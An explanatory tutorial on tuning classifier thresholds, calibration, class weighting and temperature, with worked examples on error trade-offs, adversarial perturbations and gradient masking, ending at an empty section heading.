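# Tuning a Classifier's Confidence and Sensitivity: Overfitting, Brittleness, and False Positives Against False Negatives

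## Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, medical screening tools and the filters that block harmful requests to chatbots are all classifiers, and most modern ones learn the assignment from labelled examples. Developers also choose some settings, called hyperparameters, by hand. One sets how high a score must be before the classifier raises an alarm, and others set how long training lasts or how large a step each round of learning takes. These choices affect how many alarms are false, how many real cases the classifier misses, how confident its outputs look, and how easily somebody can fool it by slightly altering an input.

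People often claim that an overfitted model, one that fits its training data too closely, is easier to manipulate, and that a more cautious model is safer. Testing either claim requires more precise terms, because "sensitive" and "cautious" each cover several properties that can change in opposite directions.

### From a logit to a decision

Suppose a website runs an image filter to find photographs of weapons. The filter is a binary classifier: "weapon" is the positive class, and everything else is negative. For each photograph the last layer of the network produces a logit, a raw number that can take any value, negative or positive. The sigmoid function then turns the logit z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

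p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Photograph D in the table below has a logit of 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. The operator has set the threshold at 0.5, so the filter flags D. If the threshold were 0.7, D would pass, although its probability would be the same.

The logit and the probability are both scores, which are numbers that a classifier gives an input before it makes a decision. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) note in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that a score need not be a probability. A threshold works on any number that tends to be higher for positives.

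| Photograph | Logit | Probability of "weapon" | True class | Outcome at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.95 | weapon | true positive |
| B | 2.2 | 0.90 | weapon | true positive |
| C | 1.4 | 0.80 | other | false positive |
| D | 0.8 | 0.69 | weapon | true positive |
| E | 0.4 | 0.60 | other | false positive |
| F | −0.2 | 0.45 | other | true negative |
| G | −0.8 | 0.31 | weapon | false negative |
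| H | −1.4 | 0.20 | other | true negative |
| I | −2.2 | 0.10 | other | true negative |
| J | −3.0 | 0.05 | other | true negative |

A classifier with more than two classes has one logit per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, which can differ from the score for "weapon". Photograph G has a weapon probability of 0.31, so at a threshold of 0.5 the filter predicts "other" with a confidence of 0.69. Its "weapon" prediction for D has the same confidence.

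The last column of the table names the four possible outcomes. A true positive is a weapon that the filter flags, and a false negative is a weapon that it misses. A false positive is a harmless photograph that it flags, and a true negative is one that it lets through. Three rates follow from the counts:

- The detection rate is the share of positives that the filter flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, here 2 of 6, or 33%.
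- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are positive, here 3 of 5, or 60%.

Unlike the detection rate and the false positive rate, precision depends on how common the positives are. If the website received a hundred times as many harmless photographs of the same kinds, the filter would raise 200 false alarms alongside its 3 correct ones, and its precision would fall to about 1.5%.

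Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

| Threshold | Flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | A, B | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | A to E | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.25 | A to G | 100% | 50% | 57% |

The best row depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every available row by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, the share of all positive–negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 positive–negative pairs. Photographs A and B each outscore all six harmless ones, D outscores five and G outscores three, which makes 20 pairs and an AUC of 20/24, or 0.83. A perfect ranking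 gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

Howard and colleagues warn that the AUC gives no guidance on which threshold to use, and that two classifiers with equal areas can perform differently at the threshold that matters. For example, a second filter might rank the ten photographs with one harmless one first, then all four weapons, then the other five harmless ones. Its AUC would also be 20/24. An operator who can tolerate no false alarms would catch two weapons with the first filter and none with the second. With one false alarm allowed, the operator would catch three with the first and all four with the second.

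Ten inputs are far too few to judge a real system, since detecting one more or one fewer weapon changes the detection rate by 25 percentage points. Any rate measured on a finite test set has this kind of sampling error. In machine learning, Howard and colleagues expect test sets of 1,000 to 100,000 inputs, ideally with the measurement repeated on five to ten independent sets.

### Ranking and calibration

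The AUC measures only discrimination, which in statistics means the ability to rank positives above negatives. Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the photographs with a weapon probability near 0.8 show weapons. The five photographs that the filter flags at a threshold of 0.5 have an average probability of 0.79, but only three of them (60%) show weapons. This suggests overconfidence, though five photographs are weak evidence.

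A classifier can rank inputs very well and still be badly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that scores every positive slightly above 0.5 and every negative slightly below, say 0.51 and 0.49. Its AUC is 1, and with a threshold of 0.5 it makes no errors. Yet every input scored 0.51 is positive, when calibration would require only about half of them to be. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but useless, like a filter that outputs 0.4 for each of the ten photographs. Its scores match the 40% that show weapons but don't distinguish those photographs from the rest.

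A classifier can have one of the two properties without the other because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve and the AUC unchanged. For example, squaring every probability in the first table lowers photograph D's score from 0.69 to 0.48 but leaves the AUC at 0.83. D now passes if the threshold stays at 0.5, but squaring the threshold as well, to 0.25, restores every original decision.

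The gap also appears in practice. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, compared 21 classifiers on 30 sets of tabular data, with five test runs on each. XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small decision trees, ranked in the better half for discrimination, with an average rank of 9.07. It failed a statistical test of calibration in 96.7% of the 150 runs, against 40% for CatBoost, a similar program. Recalibrating XGBoost's outputs after training cut the average test statistic from 8.70 to 1.26, well below the failure threshold of 1.96, and lowered its AUC by 0.6%. Manokhin acknowledges that the test mainly checks whether the average probability matches the overall rate of positives, so a model can pass while being overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. Despite this limitation, his advice to get discrimination right in training and repair calibration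 afterwards still holds, because no order-preserving correction of the scores can fix a poor ranking.

### What "sensitive" and "conservative" can mean

In medicine and statistics, sensitivity is another name for the detection rate. In research on attacks, it usually means how much a classifier's output changes when its input changes slightly, for which "input sensitivity" is a clearer term. Lowering the weapon filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 raises its detection rate from 75% to 100%, but does not change the input sensitivity of its scores, because each photograph keeps the same score and changing a pixel affects that score just as before.

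Input sensitivity can be measured in more than one way. The simplest measure is slope, which is how fast the score or the training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) changes as the input changes. Another is curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) uses curvature to define a model's smoothness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A low value means a smooth model.

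"Conservative" is worse, because it has at least three meanings and people seldom say which they intend. The weapon filter shows how little they have in common:

- A filter may be conservative in flagging only at high scores. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes both false alarms and misses two of the four weapons.
- It may be conservative in giving less extreme probabilities. Halving every logit takes photograph A from 0.95 to 0.82 and J from 0.05 to 0.18, and changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5.
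- It may be conservative in abstaining more often. If the filter refers every photograph with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer, then D, E, F and G go to the reviewer, and one of the six remaining decisions, on C, is wrong.

A developer who announces a "more conservative" filter could mean one that misses more weapons, makes the same decisions as before, or creates more work for reviewers.

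### Small changes and the people who make them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one has two parts: a way of measuring the size of a change, called a norm, and a limit on that size, written ε (epsilon). For an original input x and an altered input x′ the condition is

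‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), no single pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the limit applies to the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change others. The ℓ0 count limits how many features change, but not by how much. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated limit. If a filter classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly and an attack within the limit makes it misclassify 50 of those, its robust accuracy is 40%, and a stronger attack might reduce it further.

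This definition is used for convenience. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that limits of this kind match real threats poorly. For example, someone writing malware to evade a detector doesn't need to keep the changes small, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues still defend the definition, arguing that a model that fails under such mild conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

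The effect of a perturbation depends on how it is chosen as well as on its size. A random perturbation is chosen without regard to the classifier, while a worst-case perturbation is the most damaging change within the limit. Suppose the weapon filter were linear, with a logit equal to a weighted sum of 2,500 pixel values between 0 and 1 (plus a constant), where every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Suppose also that the limit, ε, is 0.03 per pixel. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by 2,500 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 1.5. Photograph D's logit drops from 0.8 to −0.7 and its probability from 0.69 to 0.33, below a threshold of 0.5. If a coin toss decides each pixel's direction instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03, a fiftieth as large.

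*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that, in a 2,500-dimensional example, a linear classifier is at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to worst-case changes, and that the gap widens as the dimension grows. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose class boundaries do not curve too sharply. Resistance to random noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. Random testing is also likely to miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

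Finding the worst-case change requires information about the model, and attackers differ in how much they have. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker can then take repeated small steps in that direction while keeping the total change within the limit.

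An attacker without white-box access to the target has two options. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses white-box methods to build adversarial examples against it, and submits them to the target in the hope that they fool it too. Success depends on how similar the two models are. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses its answers to choose the next input. Some query attacks use the target's scores, while others use only the predicted label, typically by finding a point on the boundary between two classes and then moving along the boundary towards the original input. The number of queries the attacker can afford, or can send before somebody notices, limits both kinds of query attack.

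Zimmer and Karame call both transfer and query attacks "black-box", whereas the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) uses that label only for transfer attacks and calls query attacks "gray-box". Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker who knows the whole system, because a model that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse isn't true. The test also has to be competent. An attack that follows gradients can fail just because the gradients are uninformative, which is called gradient masking, even though adversarial examples still exist.

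### Settings applied after training and settings that change what the model learns

The threshold and the temperature are applied after training. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the sigmoid or softmax; the halving of logits above was a temperature of 2. In a binary classifier, neither setting changes the order of the scores, so neither changes the ROC curve. The threshold selects a point on the curve, and the temperature changes which probability corresponds to each point. With more than two classes, temperature still doesn't change the predicted class, but it can change how inputs rank by confidence. An operator can adjust either setting in seconds and undo the change as quickly.

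The other settings alter what the model learns, so changing any of them requires retraining the model. Most of them act on the training loop. At each step, the training program draws a batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

| Setting | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far the weights move at each step |
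| Batch size | How many examples each step averages over |
| Weight decay | How strongly each step pulls the weights towards zero |
| Epochs | How many times training passes through the whole training set |
| Label smoothing | How much probability the training labels give to the wrong classes |
| Strength of adversarial training | How large a perturbation the training examples carry, and how hard the program searches for the worst one |

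Label smoothing replaces the usual training targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) write the target for the true class as 1 − α + α/K and the target for every other class as α/K, where K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. For the weapon filter, which has two classes, α = 0.1 lowers the target for a photograph of a weapon from 1 to 0.95. Adversarial training alters the training examples at each step to make the model misclassify them, then trains the model to classify the altered versions correctly.

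A classifier overfits when it fits its training data in ways that do not carry over to new data. Overfitting shows up as a gap between training and test performance. A filter that correctly classifies 100% of its training photographs and 85% of new ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. Developers often use label smoothing, weight decay or a shorter training run to limit overfitting.

Memorisation is narrower than overfitting and concerns single examples. A model has memorised a photograph if it classifies the photograph correctly only when trained on it. A mislabelled photograph is the obvious case, since nothing in the other photographs supports its label. A model can memorise a few hundred unusual examples out of a million and still show a small gap between training and test accuracy, so a small gap does not rule out memorisation. The definitions of overfitting and memorisation do not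 cover how much a model's output changes when a pixel changes, so experiments are needed to determine whether overfitted models are easier to manipulate. The answer may depend on whether the attacker has the model's weights, a substitute model or only the responses to queries.

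## Choosing a threshold: false positives against false negatives

If we know how a classifier's scores are distributed, we can calculate exactly what changing the threshold gains and loses. Suppose a filter's scores for negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its scores for positives follow N(2,1). The filter flags every input that scores above a threshold t.

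### One curve for each pair of distributions

If Φ(z) is the share of N(0,1) that lies below z, then the filter's two rates are

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

detection rate = 1 − Φ(t − 2)

Both rates fall as t rises. The last column of the table below gives the detection rate of a better filter, whose scores for positives follow N(4,1).

| Threshold t | False positive rate | Detection, positives at N(2,1) | Detection, positives at N(4,1) |
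|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 95% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% | 82% |

The first filter has an AUC of 0.92, which sounds good, but it misses 86% of positives when its false positive rate is 0.1%.

For the first filter, no decision rule based on the score alone does better than a threshold. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) recounts how the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that in many cases there is a most efficient rule, one with the fewest misses for a given rate of false alarms. That rule flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score is among positives than among negatives. The first filter's likelihood ratio at score x is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the inputs with the highest ratios are the ones with the highest scores. To reduce both kinds of error,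 the developer needs a score that separates the classes better, which requires more informative inputs or a better model.

### Rare positives

Precision also depends on how common positives are. If one input in 1,000 is positive, a million inputs contain 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives. The first filter then gives these results:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
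|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 639 | 49,950 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 138 | 999 | 12% |

At the loosest setting, reviewers see 78 false alarms for every real case. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that a medical model can have this combination of high AUC and very low precision because the event it predicts is rare. Tightening the threshold raises precision, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% the filter has lost most of its detections and seven of every eight alarms are still false. The better filter would catch about 820 of the 1,000 positives at the same false positive rate, with a precision of 45%.

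Because base rates are low, some language-model safety filters pass flagged inputs to a second check that uses more compute. For the same reason, researchers judge membership tests, which guess whether a record was in a model's training data, by their performance at very low false positive rates.

### Pricing the two errors

An operator who can say how costly each error is can calculate the best threshold. Let p be the calibrated probability that an input is positive, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the input is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

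p × c_FN ≥ (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 70 times as bad, the threshold is 1/71, or about 1.4%, and the operator should flag some inputs that are almost certainly harmless.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs or benefits. The cost of an error is then how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same input. In his credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. For a $100 payment, a false alarm is $22 worse than the right decision and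 a miss is $120 worse, so the bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 22/142, or about 15%. For a $1,000 payment the same calculation gives 3.8%, so the right threshold depends on the amount.

In the two-Gaussian example, the probability threshold translates into a score. The odds that an input is positive are the odds before seeing its score, 1 to 999, multiplied by the likelihood ratio e^(2x − 2). Setting these odds equal to c_FP / c_FN gives

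t = 1 + ½ ln(999 × c_FP / c_FN)

With a cost ratio of 70, the best threshold is t = 2.33, which gives a 1% false positive rate. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the total cost over a million inputs is about 54,000 units at this threshold, compared with about 61,000 at the 0.1% setting and about 75,000 at the 5% setting. Running no filter would cost 70,000, so the 5% setting is worse than no filter, even though it catches the most positives of the three.

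If false positives and false negatives count equally, the threshold t rises to 4.45. The filter then catches about 7 of the 1,000 positives and raises about 4 false alarms. No other threshold gives higher accuracy, so accuracy is a poor goal when positives are rare and misses are serious.

The formula is only as reliable as the probabilities used with it. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, usually rank inputs well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so he recommends finding their threshold by experiment. The probabilities also have to match the current base rate. If positives became ten times as common, the odds for every input would rise about tenfold, and a classifier still using the old base rate would flag too few inputs. Elkan's correction for this assumes that scores within each class keep the same distribution, which is no longer true if an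 attacker alters the positives.

Developers sometimes choose a threshold from the ROC curve, for instance by picking the point nearest the top left corner. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports finding no coherent way to choose a threshold from the curve. This is unsurprising, since the curve doesn't show the base rate or how much harm each kind of error does.

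### Capping the false positive rate

Many operators cannot quantify the harm of a miss, but they know how many false alarms they can tolerate. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the operator sets a maximum false positive rate α and looks for the classifier with the highest detection rate that stays within it. *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2018) illustrates the method with the same two distributions, N(0,1) and N(2,1). When the classes are equally common, the most accurate threshold is 1, which has a false positive rate of 16%. Capping the false positive rate at 5% raises the threshold to 1.65.

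Setting the cap doesn't require knowing the base rate or how bad each kind of error is, but the cap still implies a ratio between the two errors. If one case in 1,000 is positive, a 0.1% cap suits someone who thinks a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If one case in 100 is positive, the same cap implies a ratio of only 1.5. An operator who keeps the cap fixed while attacks become more common therefore acts as if each missed attack mattered less.

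In practice, operators do not know the distributions and have to estimate the threshold from examples. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the negatives in a sample raise an alarm. Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 inputs divided about equally between the classes. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had an actual false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better. Both methods choose a threshold whose estimated rate is close to the 5% cap, so the actual rate falls above the cap about as often as below it.

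Their remedy is to aim lower by a calculated margin. The developer holds back n negatives from training, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the k-th score becomes the threshold, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer takes the smallest k that brings this sum below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. With 1,000 held-back negatives and a 5% cap, 38 of them may score above the threshold, while the obvious method would allow 50. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions or the quality of the model. It does assume that future negatives resemble those held back.

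The developer needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) held-back negatives, because with fewer, even a threshold set at the highest held-back score may be too low. With a tolerance δ of 5%, the minimum is 59 negatives for a cap α of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A test on a few hundred harmless inputs is therefore too small to support a claimed false positive rate of 0.1%.

Capping one error rate does not limit the other. With false positives capped at 10%, the first filter misses 24% of positives, so it cannot keep both errors at 10% if it must decide every case. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) let the classifier leave inputs undecided and apply both limits to the cases it does decide. For two equally common normal classes 2 standard deviations apart, even an ideal rule that knows both distributions must leave 19.4% of inputs undecided to hold both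 errors to 10%. Their procedure, which estimates the thresholds from 500 labelled examples of each class and aims to meet both limits with at least 95% probability, left 42.2% undecided. When the classes were 3 standard deviations apart, the ideal rule decided every case and the estimated one left only 1.7% undecided. Better discrimination therefore leaves fewer cases for reviewers as well as reducing errors.

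### An attacker who lowers every score

Now suppose an attacker can alter each positive to lower its score by 0.5, which shifts the distribution of the positives from N(2,1) to N(1.5,1). The negatives and the thresholds stay the same.

| False positive rate | Detection before | Detection after | Detections lost per 1,000 positives | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 44% | 196 | 31% |
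| 1% | 37% | 20% | 168 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 6% | 82 | 59% |

The strictest threshold loses the fewest detections, but the largest share of its own detections. The attack succeeds on positives that originally scored between t and t + 0.5, because it pushes them below the threshold. At t = 1.64, that band includes 2, where the positives' scores are most concentrated, so the attack removes many detections. At t = 3.09, the band is far out in the tail and contains few positives.

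The share of detected positives that the attacker removes depends on how far their scores exceed the threshold. The tail of a normal distribution thins faster and faster, so most positives that exceed a high threshold do so narrowly. At t = 3.09, 59% of them exceed it by less than 0.5. With an exponential tail, however, the attacker would remove the same share at every threshold, and with a heavier tail the share would be smaller at the stricter threshold.

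A developer could use the same table to claim that strictness makes the filter more robust, because the strict filter loses fewer detections (82 against 196), or less robust, because it loses a larger share of its detections (59% against 31%). The number of attacks that get through matters more to the people the filter protects. After the attack, the strict filter catches 56 positives in 1,000 and the loose one catches 442.

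The operator can restore the original detection rates by lowering each threshold by 0.5, but this raises the false positive rate from 5% to 12.6%, or from 0.1% to 0.48%, nearly five times as high. Using a score that separates the classes better helps more. If the positives' scores follow N(4,1) before the attack, the same attack at a false positive rate of 0.1% reduces detection from 82% to 66%, a loss of about a fifth.

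### The most accurate boundary and its sensitivity

The effect of the attack depends on the threshold. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* that, under certain conditions, the most accurate threshold is also a fragile one. Under those conditions, moving slightly away from it makes the classifier less sensitive to manipulation but may also make it less accurate.

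Their classifier takes a single number x, whose distribution in each class is known, and divides the number line at one or more boundaries. The adversary manipulates the data by changing the distributions' parameters, such as their means. Sensitivity is the rate at which accuracy changes with the parameter that affects it most. This differs from input sensitivity, which is measured on a single input. The two are related, though, because lowering every positive's score by 0.5 also lowers the positives' mean by 0.5.

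The proof relies on accuracy being at its peak at the best boundary. Its slope there is zero, so a small move of the boundary reduces accuracy very little. Changing a parameter generally moves the best boundary, which means that the parameter's effect on accuracy, the sensitivity, must vary with the boundary's position. Moving the boundary in one of the two directions therefore reduces sensitivity, and for a small move the reduction is proportional to the distance moved.

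Suppose that in the two-Gaussian example the classes are equally common and the attacker controls only the positives' mean. The most accurate threshold is 1, with an accuracy of 84.1%. Lowering it to 0.8 reduces accuracy to 83.7% and sensitivity by a fifth. After an attack that lowers the positives' scores by 0.5, the threshold of 0.8 is more accurate, at 77.3% against 76.6%. The less sensitive filter flags more, so a filter that flags conservatively would be the wrong choice here. Al Makdah and colleagues found gains of similar size in their own example, with classes of unequal spread. Their less sensitive classifier was 1.3 percentage points less accurate on unaltered data, but 0.9 and 1.3 points more accurate under two attacks.

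The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that one parameter affects accuracy more than any other. The second is that at least one boundary would have to move if that parameter changed, and that the two classes' densities, weighted by how common each class is, have different slopes there. The first assumption fails in an ordinary case, although Al Makdah and colleagues call the conditions mild. If the attacker can shift the negatives' mean as well as the positives', the two means have equal effects at the threshold of 1. Moving the threshold either way makes one of the effects larger, so the most accurate threshold is also the least sensitive one nearby, and there is no trade-off. Al Makdah and colleagues acknowledge that ties can break the result, and they show an example in which a different measure, the Euclidean norm of all the effects, restores it. That measure does not restore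 the result in the symmetric two-Gaussian case.

The result also applies only to boundaries close to the most accurate one for a fixed pair of distributions. It does not imply that accurate classifiers are more fragile than inaccurate ones. A filter that flags nothing is useless, yet it has zero sensitivity by this measure. When Al Makdah and colleagues let the distributions vary, the lowest achievable sensitivity fell as accuracy rose, because both improve when the classes are further apart. Moving the positives from N(2,1) to N(4,1) raises the best accuracy from 84% to 98% and cuts sensitivity by more than three quarters.

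Their conclusion that tuning cannot improve the trade-off therefore holds when the score is fixed and only the boundaries are being chosen. The theorem does not cover changes to the score itself. A neural network learns its score from thousands of input values, and training can change how far apart the classes are and how far an attacker can move them.

### Class weights and resampling

Developers who want to catch more positives often change the training instead of the threshold. They can give each positive a larger weight in the loss, duplicate positives (oversampling) or discard negatives (undersampling). With enough data and a flexible enough model, all three have the same effect as lowering the threshold.

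Elkan showed that multiplying the weight or number of negatives by p* / (1 − p*) makes a classifier that decides at 0.5 behave as if its threshold were p*. For a threshold of 1/71, the factor is 1/70, which is equivalent to counting every positive 70 times. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, explain that the true probability in the reweighted data is a strictly increasing function of the true probability in the original data, so the ranking and the ROC curve don't change.

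In the two-Gaussian example with one positive in 1,000, balancing the classes moves the score at which the predicted probability reaches 0.5 from 4.45 to 1. Detection rises from 0.7% to 84%, and the false positive rate rises from about 4 in a million to 16%. Lowering the original model's threshold would have had exactly the same effect, though a developer who looks only at detection might think the model has learned to recognize positives. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that, with 10% positives, a pretrained network missed about 80% of them at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1, the base rate, brought its average accuracy across the two classes closer to the best achievable without retraining the network.

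In most measurements on real data, rebalancing the classes changes the ranking little. Andersen and colleagues retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Oversampling changed the AUC by −0.002, undersampling by −0.004, and SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones, by −0.01. All three made the predicted risks less accurate. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested five smaller datasets and found that the average AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.861 with class weights and to 0.867 with SMOTE, but fell to 0.839 with undersampling.

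These differences can arise because real training departs from the ideal case in several ways. Undersampling throws away information. On Liu's most unbalanced dataset, it left only about 50 training examples, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies grew from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a control model trained on equally few examples did just as badly. But the control's examples were also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of a small sample and a false base rate. SMOTE changes what the positives look like as well as how many there are, and Liu found that the standard correction for a changed base rate does not fix the resulting probabilities.

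Weighting can also change how a model with limited capacity ranks inputs, because the weights influence which patterns it uses that capacity to learn. Sakho and colleagues studied decision trees of fixed depth. Weighted and unweighted trees had operating points on the same precision–detection curve when the probability of a positive rose linearly with a single input, but weighting could improve the tree when the positives were concentrated in an isolated peak.

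Large neural networks have the opposite problem, since class weights may end up having no effect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and found strong effects early in training that later faded. For most class weights, the final network was indistinguishable from an unweighted one. Once a network can separate the training classes completely, every training example ends up on the right side of the boundary, however heavily it is weighted. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, restored part of the effect, so the result of a class weight depended on an unrelated setting.

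*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies the middle ground, in which developers retrain only a network's last layer on a limited number of examples. Class weights work in this setting but have to be larger than the class ratio suggests. With 20% positives and one input dimension for every five examples, the paper's formula for equalizing the two error rates gives each positive a weight of 7, although negatives outnumber positives only 4 to 1. If the number of dimensions exceeds twice the number of positive examples, no finite weight equalizes the error rates. Developers who follow Elkan's advice to train on the data as they are and then set the threshold don't have to guess how strongly a network will respond to class weights.

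## Temperature and apparent robustness

An operator can change a classifier's confidence after training by adjusting the temperature T, which divides every logit. With K classes and logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / (e^(z_1 / T) + … + e^(z_K / T))

The standard softmax has a temperature of 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a lower one pushes the largest probability towards 1.

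Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T doesn't change the predicted class. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proves this by comparing two classes at a time. The division raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1/T, and a ratio above 1 stays above 1 at any positive power.

Changing the temperature does not change how a binary classifier ranks inputs by confidence, but it can change the ranking when there are more than two classes. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one photograph a top logit that is 2 above the second-highest and 12 above the third, and gives another photograph a top logit that is 2.5 above both others. At a temperature of 1, the first photograph has the higher confidence, 0.881 against 0.859. At 0.5, the second does, 0.987 against 0.982. A system that abstains below a certain confidence, or mixes two classifiers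 according to their confidence, can therefore behave differently after a change of temperature, even though each classifier still predicts the same classes.

Developers adjust the temperature mainly to repair calibration, a method called temperature scaling. They take labelled examples that the model did not train on and choose the T that minimizes the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. For the ten photographs in the weapon filter's table, the best T is about 1.23. This lowers the average probability for the five flagged photographs from 0.79 to 0.75, which is still well above the 60% of them that show weapons, because T is also fitted to the five photographs that the filter let through.

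### A gradient too small to follow

Temperature can also make a classifier look robust when it is not. Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is 5 higher than the other's. The loss is −ln p, where p is the confidence in the true class, and it changes with the logit gap at a rate of (1 − p)/T, where T is the temperature.

| Temperature | Gap divided by T | Confidence | Slope of the loss |
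|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.01 | 500 | 1 − 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ |

This slope is a factor in the gradient that a white-box attacker follows, so if the slope is zero, the whole gradient is zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the confidence p is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1, and a program that then computes 1 − p gets exactly zero. A more careful program can keep the tiny value. At 0.01, even a careful program gets zero, because the value is below the smallest positive number, about 10⁻⁴⁵, in the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use.

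Gradient masking leaves the attacker with no direction to follow, although the photograph is exactly as close to the class boundary as before.

A small gradient does not always stop an attack. Under the maximum norm, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative white-box attack, usually uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. A gradient of 10⁻²¹ therefore moves the image as far as a gradient of 1, and the attack stalls only when the gradient rounds to zero.

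### Defensive distillation

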